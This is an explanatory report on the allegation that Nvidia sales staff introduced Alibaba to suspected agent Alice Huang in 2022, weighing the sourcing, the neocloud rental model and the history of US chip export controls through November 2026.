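# The report that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang as a way around US chip export controls

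## The report, the companies and the people in it

In mid-November 2026, the American technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had introduced Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, to Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US officials now suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's sales team made the introduction in 2022, months before the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*, which relied on three people with direct knowledge of the matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before US chip curbs*, adds that there were two introductions, meant to give Alibaba access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

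The allegation about 2022 is limited to introductions made by Nvidia sales staff, and the account does not attribute them to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. US export controls did not yet cover the Southeast Asian route, as Stanciuc points out, so the introductions as described did not breach them. Nor did the introductions themselves move any chips to China. The Information's summary links Alice Huang to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, but only to describe who she is. Smuggling would be a separate, later act, and it remains an allegation. As of late November 2026, no authority had found that Megaspeed, the company she once ran, had violated the rules, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

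The wording changed as other outlets covered the story. The Information used "workaround" in its headline. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's retelling on 18 November, stressed that the introductions came before the curbs. On the same day, the Russian site 3DNews ran a headline to the effect that Nvidia had helped Alibaba evade US sanctions. Sanctions and export controls are separate bodies of law, and a company cannot evade a control before it takes effect.

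### Who is who

Nvidia had a market value of about $4.5 trillion in early November 2026, based on figures in ChinaTechNews' *Beyond Nvidia* (2026). Jensen Huang and Alice Huang share a surname but are not related. Their personal relationship led to his resignation in November 2026, and he returned 11 days later. An earlier article, The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, dates the relationship to at least 2023. That is after the introductions, though the relationship may have begun earlier.

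Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, was new to the business of renting out computing power in 2022. She later controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out access to it. AsiaOne reports that she transferred her ownership to another Singapore entity, Swiftdata, in late 2023 but was still chief executive in June 2025, when US officials working with the Singapore authorities interviewed her during an on-site check. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025. Beijing denies that she is a spy.

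Accounts of Megaspeed's origin differ slightly. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huang founded the company in 2023 and won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation. According to business filings, the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. That November it became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that brings preferred access to chips. The four days make more sense if counted from the change of ownership in November 2023, which Stanciuc places only days before the partner status. In either account, Megaspeed had neither its present name nor its standing with Nvidia in 2022, so the sales staff were introducing Alibaba to a person with plans rather than an established supplier. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed eventually became Nvidia's largest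 customer in Southeast Asia.

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also runs a large cloud business and develops AI models. It deals with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary. Cheong and Liang (2026) found in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Apex dates from July 2023 and is registered at a building that Alibaba leases with Lazada, its Southeast Asian shopping arm. People familiar with Megaspeed told the Financial Times that Alibaba was Megaspeed's anchor customer and largest client, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Chip Pitch Tied to China Scrutiny as Alice Huang Cited Alibaba* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its Entity List, which bars companies from receiving US technology without a licence. Alibaba calls the listing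 of Apex a mistake.

Shanghai Century Litong, which operates inside China, rents out servers and is an Nvidia preferred cloud partner. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), a Reuters investigation, used corporate records to connect it and related firms to Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, and to her husband, the investment executive Kang Wei. Century Litong is not a Megaspeed subsidiary. Its servers matter because they were in Shanghai, where certain Nvidia chips could not lawfully be sent without a licence, though the records do not establish that the servers contained any of these chips.

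### Why chips by the thousand, and what a licence is

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers as the model processes an enormous amount of text. One chip would take too long, so they split the work among thousands of chips, connected so they can exchange results throughout training. Customers who train models rent clusters of tens of thousands of chips, according to electroneconomics in *CoreWeave's Contract Machine*. Running the finished model for the public takes still more chips.

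In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. That was enough to fine-tune (adapt) an existing frontier model, but training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. Tencent, another Chinese technology giant, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. One Shanghai record in the Reuters investigation listed 128 servers with eight chips each, at up to $450,000 a server. That comes to as much as $57.6 million for 1,024 chips, excluding the cost of a building and electricity.

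The US government treats these chips as a security matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, found that the chips could support military intelligence work and weapons of mass destruction. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is based on that finding. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries, companies or uses. To get a licence for a particular transaction, the exporter tells the government what the item is, who will receive it and what for, and the government may refuse. Most American goods are exported without a licence, but advanced AI chips bound for China have needed one since October 2022. In practice, the controls have largely blocked direct sales of Nvidia's most powerful models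 to China.

The controls still apply after a chip has left the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export first as an actual shipment or transmission out of the country. BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations) explains that the agency's authority also covers re-exports, from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A server that Nvidia's suppliers sell lawfully to a company in Malaysia can therefore still need an American licence before anyone sends it on to Shanghai. Moving controlled chips to a user or country that the rules forbid is called diversion, or smuggling when it is deliberate.

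### How a neocloud works

Megaspeed is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company whose main business is buying AI chips and renting out their computing power. Amazon and Google also rent out computing power, but they can pay for their data centres with profits from other businesses. A neocloud mostly spends other people's money, and an introduction to Alibaba would have been valuable because of the order in which a neocloud raises that money.

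A neocloud signs a customer, borrows against the contract, buys the chips and installs them in a data centre, then repays the lender from the rent it collects. The best-known American example is CoreWeave. Its customers rent whole clusters for about four years on average and pay 15 to 25 per cent of the contract's value in advance, according to Lockwood's profile of the company. In *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found from CoreWeave's filings that lenders were earning 9.12 per cent on loans against the money that customers had contracted to pay.

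If a customer signs a four-year, $100 million contract (an invented figure) for the 128 servers above and pays a fifth up front, the neocloud has $20 million in hand. It needs roughly another $38 million for the servers, and the contract lets it show a bank $80 million in future payments, when it would otherwise have very little to show.

Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom* describes a Catch-22 for newcomers: many customers will not commit until they have seen chips in a building, the neocloud cannot buy chips without a loan, and lenders want a signed customer first. Few newcomers land a strong customer with their first deal, but Alice Huang did, according to two of The Information's three sources. They said that the introductions helped her win Alibaba as a customer, and that once she had, she obtained bank loans to pay for Nvidia chips.

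A customer can also provide much of the financing that would otherwise come from a lender. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* reports that some neoclouds demand the full value of a contract in advance and can fund an entire cluster from such payments. Apex made large prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and took some of their assets as collateral. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry. They leave little difference between renting chips and paying for them, but the difference still matters legally. According to China Money Network, the controls bar Chinese companies from owning certain advanced chips but have let them lease capacity abroad, subject to restrictions.

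Nvidia gains when neoclouds succeed because its products are their largest purchase. In January 2026 it paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares, and The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares it to a central bank for companies that widen the market for its chips beyond the technology giants. Nvidia made these commitments years after 2022, and they are not evidence of what its sales staff intended then, but they make it unsurprising that a chip seller would find customers for the companies that buy its chips.

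### Exporting, renting and introducing

Headlines about this affair run together three acts that the law has treated very differently.

Shipping advanced AI chips to China without the required licence is illegal, whether they leave from California or from a warehouse in Malaysia. US investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed did this. Proof would be hardware found in China or records tracing it there. Large purchases don't prove it, because an order for servers bound for Malaysia looks the same whether the servers stay there or move on. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, and AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that nothing in them shows hardware reaching China.

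Renting, or remote access, is different because the chips stay where they are. A Chinese engineer sends data and instructions over a network to a data centre in Johor, for example, and receives the results the same way. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require the physical chip, but Tan judges remote access more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis. It was also legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, even if the data centre was in the United States. However, Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes a May 2025 warning that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could, in some circumstances, require a licence. BIS's enforcement staff have also treated shipping and renting separately. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*,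 in a review that began in the summer of 2026 they listed countries with black markets that move chips into China, and made a second list of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. Washington did not begin to require licences for certain overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies until November 2026.

Critics of the rental trade respond that banning the sale of a chip makes little sense if the same buyer can rent its full computing power in a nearby country. That argument is about what the law should be, and it doesn't make past rentals smuggling. The House has taken it seriously enough to pass a bill.

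When a salesperson introduces a customer to a supplier, no hardware moves and nobody gains access to anything until the two make a deal. If that deal is a lawful rental, the introduction helped bring about something lawful. It would look much worse if the salesperson knew that the supplier planned to send chips into China unlawfully, but The Information's sources described the aim as access in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's staff may have been doing ordinary sales work for a promising new buyer, or they may have seen restrictions coming and wanted Alibaba to have a way around them. The two introductions in 2022, on their own, are consistent with either motive.

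## The 2022 introductions, as reported in November 2026

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported in The Information that Nvidia's sales staff introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang twice in 2022, which led to Alibaba becoming her customer. In their account, having Alibaba as a customer then helped her get bank loans to pay for Nvidia chips. The aim was for Alibaba to use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

In this account, Nvidia's staff only had to introduce Alice Huang to a strong first customer, which most new neoclouds lack. Nvidia did not have to lend her money, cut its prices or ship anything to China. If the account is right, Nvidia benefited when she spent the borrowed money on its products.

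### What the three sources said

All three of the reporters' sources described the introductions. Two of them said that the introductions helped Alice Huang win Alibaba, and that she then got the loans. One said that Nvidia had also introduced Alibaba to other companies for the same purpose. Osawa and Liu could not identify those companies, according to Stanciuc.

All the claims come from the same three people, so the smaller groups cited for some of them add no new sources. The third person doesn't necessarily dispute the claim about the loans. A salesperson who set up a meeting, for example, would know that it took place but might know nothing about Alice Huang's bank.

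The Information says its three sources have "direct knowledge", which in journalism normally means that they took part in events or saw the evidence themselves. That is better than a secondhand account. But readers can't tell whether the sources worked for Nvidia, Alibaba, Alice Huang or somebody else, and by November 2026 people in all of those groups had reasons to care how the story was told. Someone from Alibaba might prefer the idea to have been Nvidia's, while an Nvidia employee might prefer to remember a routine sales call that other people later misused.

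The word "workaround" depends on the purpose of the introductions, but it is less clear how many sources supported the claim about purpose than how many supported the claim that the introductions took place. Stanciuc attributes the aim of reaching chips in Southeast Asia to the report as a whole. At least one source must have shared that view, since the claim about other companies was that Nvidia had introduced them "for this purpose". A reader who accepts that three people saw or arranged the introductions could still reasonably ask how many of them knew what Nvidia's staff intended.

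Other news organisations have reported some of the later steps. The week before Osawa and Liu's article came out, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed internal records covering 2024 and 2025 that include very large deals between Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. These reports make it hard to doubt that Alice Huang's company and Alibaba did business of the kind the three sources described, but they don't show who introduced the two sides.

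A pitch Alice Huang made years later gives the claim about the loans some indirect support, though it doesn't prove it. China Money Network, citing the Financial Times, reports that in early 2025 she and Kang Wei tried to raise money for a data centre in Southeast Asia worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They told potential backers that getting Nvidia chips would not be a problem, and one investor said the pair named Alibaba as a client for the project. The pitch was to investors rather than banks and for a different project, but it used Alibaba's name to raise money, much as in the account of the loans.

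The many retellings add no evidence. The Next Web stated that it had not independently verified the report, and SETN, a Taiwanese broadcaster that ran two items on 18 November, also relied on what Osawa and Liu had written. Stronger confirmation would have to come from a record made in 2022, such as a message from an Nvidia salesperson setting up one of the meetings, or from a loan agreement that cites Alibaba as a customer.

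### The missing dates

The account puts the introductions in 2022, but Stanciuc gives no date, bank or amount for the loans she describes. The dates matter because Megaspeed took its present name and became an Nvidia Cloud Partner in 2023, after the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex also dates from 2023.

If Alibaba signed with Alice Huang in 2022, it must have done so through another entity, or through Megaspeed under its earlier name. If it signed in the second half of 2023, the introductions came before the controls, but the contract, the loans and the chip purchases came after them. Everyone involved would have known that Alibaba could no longer freely buy Nvidia's best chips for use in China. The later date fits the corporate records better, and it would make "workaround" a fair description of the deal, whatever the sales staff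 had been thinking a year earlier. In either case, the controls still didn't cover the route through Southeast Asia.

According to Stanciuc, one of the sources described Megaspeed itself as a company that Nvidia introduced to Alibaba, although it had not yet taken that name. Most likely, the source or the writer used the familiar name for whatever business Alice Huang had at the time. It is therefore unclear which company, if any, she was representing when Nvidia's staff made the introductions.

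### A workaround before the rule

In the first half of 2022, Alibaba could still buy Nvidia's A100, then its leading AI chip, and install it in China. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 there, as Nvidia disclosed to investors a few days later. A general rule followed in October. Introductions made "months before" the controls therefore probably took place in the first half of the year or in early summer. It is not obvious why Alibaba would then have needed a newcomer in Southeast Asia to get chips it could order directly.

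The reporting explains more clearly why the route worked than why anyone wanted it so early. US controls in 2022 did not cover chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, and Stanciuc points out that Washington moved to close that route only in the week the article appeared. This explains the choice of region, but it doesn't establish that anyone at Nvidia or Alibaba foresaw the controls. The Information's headline and summary use both "workaround" and "months before" without explaining why anyone wanted a workaround that early.

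Those involved may well have foreseen the export controls. The US had already cut Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, off from chips made with American technology, and a Chinese company planning to train large AI models had good reason to wonder whether it would be next. It also had reason to act early, because setting up an overseas data centre means finding a site, raising the money, ordering the servers and connecting the power. A company that waited for the rule would go without chips for a year or more. If those involved did foresee the controls, "workaround" correctly describes their intention, even though the rule didn't exist yet. Preparing for a rule before it is made is generally lawful.

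The introductions may also have had little to do with export controls when Nvidia made them. Alibaba had a business in Southeast Asia through Lazada, and cloud companies ordinarily want computing power near their customers. Nvidia also had ordinary reasons to help a new buyer find work for its chips. The controls came months later and gave the arrangement a second, much more valuable use. People looking back from November 2026, with Alice Huang in the news as a suspected spy, might then describe the introductions in terms of that later use.

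The exact month would help decide between these readings. An introduction in January 2022 looks more like ordinary business, or at most general caution, while one in July, when new restrictions were close, is more suspicious. Messages mentioning the coming rules would be better evidence than either date.

The claim about other companies has only one source. If Nvidia introduced Alibaba to several possible suppliers in Southeast Asia during the same months, then Alice Huang was one candidate among several, and the introductions look less like a personal favour to her and more like a plan. That would ease concerns about a suspected Chinese agent's influence inside Nvidia but add to concerns about Nvidia's attitude to export controls. If the other introductions came after October 2022, they would be the more familiar case of a supplier helping a customer it could no longer serve in China.

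Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that Alibaba and Tencent had held discussions with Nvidia when the rules stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips for use in China but let them use the same chips inside the United States. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was already renting such chips from the American company Oracle, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement, and the state-owned carrier China Telecom had looked for a similar deal. Nvidia's contact with Alibaba over access outside China was therefore not limited to Alice Huang. Osawa and Liu add the early date and the claim that Nvidia's sales staff made the introductions to her.

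The founder of The Information has said that the article shows "how it was done", a phrase that Stanciuc quotes. That is a large claim to base on what the three sources described. Their account may well show how Alice Huang found the customer that made her business possible, but showing how chips got into China, if they did, would require evidence about shipments.

### What 3DNews changed

The Russian site 3DNews retold the story on 18 November, but its version differed from the original report on the date of the introductions, the law involved and the person responsible.

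3DNews misreports the introductions as having come several years before the 2022 controls. The Information wrote "months", and so did SETN in *美媒爆輝達曾助阿里巴巴規避管制 牽線黃樂取得晶片*, the later of its two items. Both introductions and the first controls date from 2022, so they cannot have been several years apart. 3DNews may have confused the 2022 controls with the restrictions of November 2026, which came about four years after the introductions and were also in the news that week.

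The error also helps Nvidia, because it removes the best reason to believe 3DNews's harsh headline. An introduction in the spring of 2022 is close enough to the October 2022 chip rule that one could reasonably suspect the salesperson of trying to get around it. Hardly anyone would suspect that if the introduction had happened in 2018 or 2019, as 3DNews reported.

According to that headline, Nvidia helped Alibaba evade sanctions. Sanctions usually forbid or limit dealings with a named person, company or country, and Alibaba was not under any such ban in 2022, so Nvidia was free to have it as a customer. The later rule required a licence to send particular chips to a particular country. News reports often use "sanctions" loosely for both kinds of rule, so that word is a small fault. "Evade" is more misleading, because it implies that a rule was already in force.

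SETN, like 3DNews, implied that the controls already existed when Nvidia made the introductions. In *美媒爆輝達2022年當「中間人」！ 牽線阿里巴巴搭上黃樂繞過晶片禁令*, it called Nvidia a "middleman" and described Alibaba as getting around a chip ban, although the item's own summary places the introductions before the controls. Four hours later, SETN ran a headline describing Nvidia as helping Alibaba evade controls, which gets the body of law right but keeps the same implication. The original headline is partly to blame. "Workaround on U.S. Export Controls" is accurate if it describes what the arrangement later made possible, but a hurried reader or translator will take it to mean that Nvidia was dodging a law that already existed.

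SETN's earlier item also mentions that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, accused Nvidia of knowingly selling to China. His accusation was about sales, though readers could easily take it as confirming the introductions because the two appear together.

The third change, the most serious for an individual, is that 3DNews's headline tied the contact with Alice Huang to Jensen Huang, whereas Osawa and Liu attribute the introductions to the sales team. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* gives "at least 2023" as the earliest date for Jensen and Alice Huang's relationship, which doesn't support a claim that he arranged anything in 2022.

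Jensen Huang was close to Nvidia's sales chief, however, judging by the title of The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers*. The article reports that Jay Puri, who long led sales but has since left the post, was for years the person major customers turned to when they wanted chips or attention, and that Alice Huang was among them. She was new to the business in the first half of 2022 and can hardly have been a major customer then, so Puri probably dealt with her mostly in later years. The article's summary does not connect him with the introductions. His role makes it plausible that senior people at Nvidia learned of her through the sales department, but it doesn't show whether Jensen Huang knew in 2022 that his staff were putting Alibaba in touch with her.

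### The replies

Nvidia does not appear to have replied publicly to the account of the introductions, though it has answered other questions about Megaspeed. When Reuters reported on Megaspeed's contracts in December, Nvidia said its "policy is to comply", a phrase quoted in the headline of *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That statement is compatible with the three sources' account, because introducing two companies to each other did not breach the controls.

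Jensen Huang gave Congress a fuller defence in prepared remarks, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026). He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Because these statements concern sales and what happened to the hardware afterwards, they could all be true even if Nvidia's sales staff introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022 with future restrictions in mind. A reply to Osawa and Liu would have to address whether the introductions took place, who approved them, and why the staff thought Alibaba needed a supplier in Southeast Asia.

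Alibaba doesn't appear to have answered the account in public either. It declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about its business with Megaspeed a week before the article about the introductions. Newtalk's *路透：Megaspeed涉133億美元輝達AI硬體合約* (2026) reports that Alibaba has since disputed the blacklisting of Apex and said that the subsidiary never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the contracts. Like Jensen Huang's denial, Alibaba's denial of diversion does not address how the relationship began.

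A lawsuit may eventually lead Alibaba to disclose more. On 19 November a shareholder, Withida Bihan, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York, accusing the company of inflating its share price by concealing its ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Cameron (2026), in *Nvidia fallout grows as Alibaba sued over suspected spy link*, reports that the complaint draws on the Financial Times and covers people who held shares between 23 May 2024 and 11 November 2026. The introductions fall outside that period, and Bihan doesn't need them to make her case. But if the suit reaches the exchange of documents, her lawyers will have good reason to ask how Alibaba came to know Alice Huang.

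Megaspeed has issued a general denial of wrongdoing, but it also left Reuters' questions about the contracts unanswered. The company may know little about the events of 2022, since most of what is now Megaspeed took shape in 2023. Alice Huang would know much more, because she was the only person present both at the introductions and at the bank. There is no sign that she has replied publicly.

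## What US export rules allowed between 2022 and mid-November 2026

From August 2022 until mid-November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in Singapore or Malaysia that it could not freely buy for use in China. The exceptions concerned weapons and military intelligence. US officials rewrote the chip rules several times, but every version they enforced depended on where the hardware went and, from November 2023, on who was acquiring it.

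### Why renting fell outside the rules

The legal position on renting out computing power is much older than the chip controls. In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether cloud computing counted as exporting. BIS (2009) replied that it did not, because a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about its customers' nationality. BIS restated the position in a later opinion about software that customers use online without downloading it.

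Even under the 2009 letter, a provider would still be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions. An American who knew that the service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, needed a licence. Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS wrote the letter to one company about the facts that company had described, and warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

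Cloud companies nevertheless treated the letter as settled policy. BSA, a software industry group, reminded BIS of it in December 2023, when the agency was considering limits on remote access. There was also a practical case for the policy. Customs officers cannot inspect remote computing the way they inspect a shipment of servers, and the company that wrote in 2008 pointed out that a provider cannot see which program its customer is running.

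### 2022: a letter to Nvidia, then a general rule

The licence requirement of 26 August 2022 began as an "is informed" letter. It took effect at once and covered future exports of the A100 and H100, and of systems containing them, to China, Hong Kong and Russia, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). BIS can send such a letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) describes these letters as rare. They bind only the companies that receive them, in this case Nvidia and its rival AMD.

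Nvidia expected to lose up to $400 million in sales, McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. The government soon permitted the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and allowed it to handle orders through its Hong Kong facility, according to a second filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Shipments to Singapore and Malaysia were unaffected throughout.

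The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this private arrangement with a public rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a restricted chip by how fast it exchanges data with other chips and by its computing performance. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. BIS calculated performance by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

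The controls applied only to chips that met both thresholds. The A100 narrowly met both: it performs 312 trillion such operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China until the autumn of 2023. Alibaba could therefore lawfully buy nearly equivalent chips in China for about a year after the controls began.

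Under the October 2022 rule, anyone sending a restricted chip to China, or moving one within China, needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The requirement depended on where the chip was going, so Alibaba could have bought H100s and installed them in its own data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, without going through a rental company. If the introductions to Alice Huang were meant as a legal workaround, they offered more protection than the first version of the rules required.

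### 2023: the headquarters test

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revised rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped the data-exchange threshold that had allowed exports of the A800. Because BIS feared diversion from other countries, the rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen of them, but not to Singapore or Malaysia.

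The revision's ownership rule mattered more to Alibaba. Exporters now needed a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if they knew the chips were destined for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise keep training AI models on servers they set up in other countries. From that date Apex, as an Alibaba subsidiary, could not receive H100s in Singapore without a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny.

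Apex could still rent the chips from another company. The rule's wording left some room for argument, because BIS listed the "end-user" among the parties whose Chinese headquarters could bring a transaction under the rule, and in ordinary speech a company that rents a chip is its user. But in the same document BIS asked the public what further regulations it might need for cloud providers whose customers develop powerful AI models, and it would have had little reason to ask if those customers already needed a licence. Covington advised clients in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule placed no restrictions on such providers.

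CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS against controls on American cloud companies with Chinese customers, partly because few Chinese organisations were likely to want American cloud services while the gap in computing power between China and other countries remained small. It also judged that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies running their own data centres abroad. It gave less attention to companies like Megaspeed, which was neither an American cloud company nor, on paper, a Chinese one.

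The headquarters test made such companies valuable. Before November 2023, a Chinese technology group could buy or rent H100s in Malaysia. After that, it could still rent them but needed a licence from BIS to buy them. Megaspeed changed owners and became an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2023. The timing would fit a plan to serve Chinese customers who had just lost the right to buy, but demand for AI chips also rose sharply everywhere that year.

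Megaspeed's ownership also mattered legally, because the test was where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. Alice Huang's nationality did not settle that question. If a Chinese company ultimately controlled Megaspeed, and a seller knew this or was aware that it was highly probable, then every sale of restricted chips to Megaspeed after 17 November 2023 needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

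### 2025: a rule withdrawn and a warning issued

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control chip exports almost everywhere. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 required licences for chip exports to most countries and introduced controls on the weights of some AI models. Close allies were exempt, but Singapore and Malaysia did not qualify. A large order of H100s for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would have needed US approval whoever owned the buyer, giving officials a chance to ask who the tenants would be.

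The AI diffusion rule was formally in effect from publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave companies 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Renting chips in Southeast Asia stayed lawful, and so did selling them there to companies without a Chinese parent.

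On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a warning aimed at the chip rental trade. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) described three situations in which someone might need a licence: selling chips to a data-centre company that will use them to train AI models for Chinese companies, using chips already in a data centre for such training, and, for Americans, supporting it in other ways. In each case, a licence might be needed only if the person knew that the resulting model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

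That condition did not affect most commercial rentals. A neocloud did not need a licence to train a shopping assistant for Alibaba, and the statement did not cover customers who rent chips only to run a finished model. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that the guidance BIS issued that day did not have the status of official rules. But the guidance updated the advice in BIS's earlier opinions, and a provider could no longer safely assume that it could ignore who its customers were.

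The definition of knowledge created a difficulty for providers, because the same large language model can draft advertisements and sort intercepted messages, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to disclose the second use. Hughes Hubbard thought the warning especially relevant to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use, because awareness of a high probability of military use counts as knowledge. The Pentagon has since accused Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Alibaba denies. A supplier that read the accusation and asked no questions would be in a weaker position than one that rented to Alibaba in 2023. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had not broken any rules.

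### The H20 and the H200

The government repeatedly changed which chips China could buy directly. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits and sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one. Like earlier requirements, this one covered shipments to China and to companies with a Chinese parent company. By that August the government had begun to approve some sales, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue.

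Whether a chip needs a licence depends on where the seller sends it and who receives it, and a billing address does not establish either. In that period, Nvidia's quarterly revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose by 80 per cent to $10.1 billion, while revenue from customers invoiced in China fell to $2.8 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Although the two figures together might suggest diversion, Nvidia said that it almost always shipped the Singapore-billed products elsewhere, and that US-based customers accounted for 99 per cent of the Singapore-billed revenue from controlled data-centre products.

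In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Alibaba could then apply to import a chip far more powerful than the A100, which the US had cut off in 2022. Nvidia still needed a licence for each sale, so the new policy did not excuse unlicensed shipments. It also did not affect renting chips abroad, which remained the only way to use the newer Blackwell models.

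### Congress and remote access

Some members of Congress thought that BIS lacked clear power to regulate the renting of chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the agency its authority, mostly covers the movement of goods, software and technology. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS also regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. It would not itself ban anything, since BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which chips and users needed a licence.

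The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed the bill again in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. A House vote has no legal force until the Senate agrees and the president signs. On 16 November 2026, BIS used its existing power over hardware to begin requiring licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

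The bill's supporters wanted a new power because they believed, or at least feared, that the old law did not cover the practice, which makes it harder to argue that the earlier rentals were illegal. The size of the majority that backed the bill makes it just as hard to argue that the practice was harmless.

### Whether anyone "evaded" the rules

Section 764.2 of the Export Administration Regulations makes evasion a separate offence by forbidding any action taken with intent to evade the regulations. Arranging one's business so that a rule does not apply is not evasion, just as a person may move abroad to pay less tax but may not hide income. Renting chips in Malaysia because the law forbids importing them into China is lawful, provided the rental is genuine.

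The introductions reportedly came before the chip rules, and the US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. A prosecutor therefore could not charge a salesperson with breaking the October 2022 rule by arranging a meeting that spring, even if the salesperson had guessed exactly what BIS would do.

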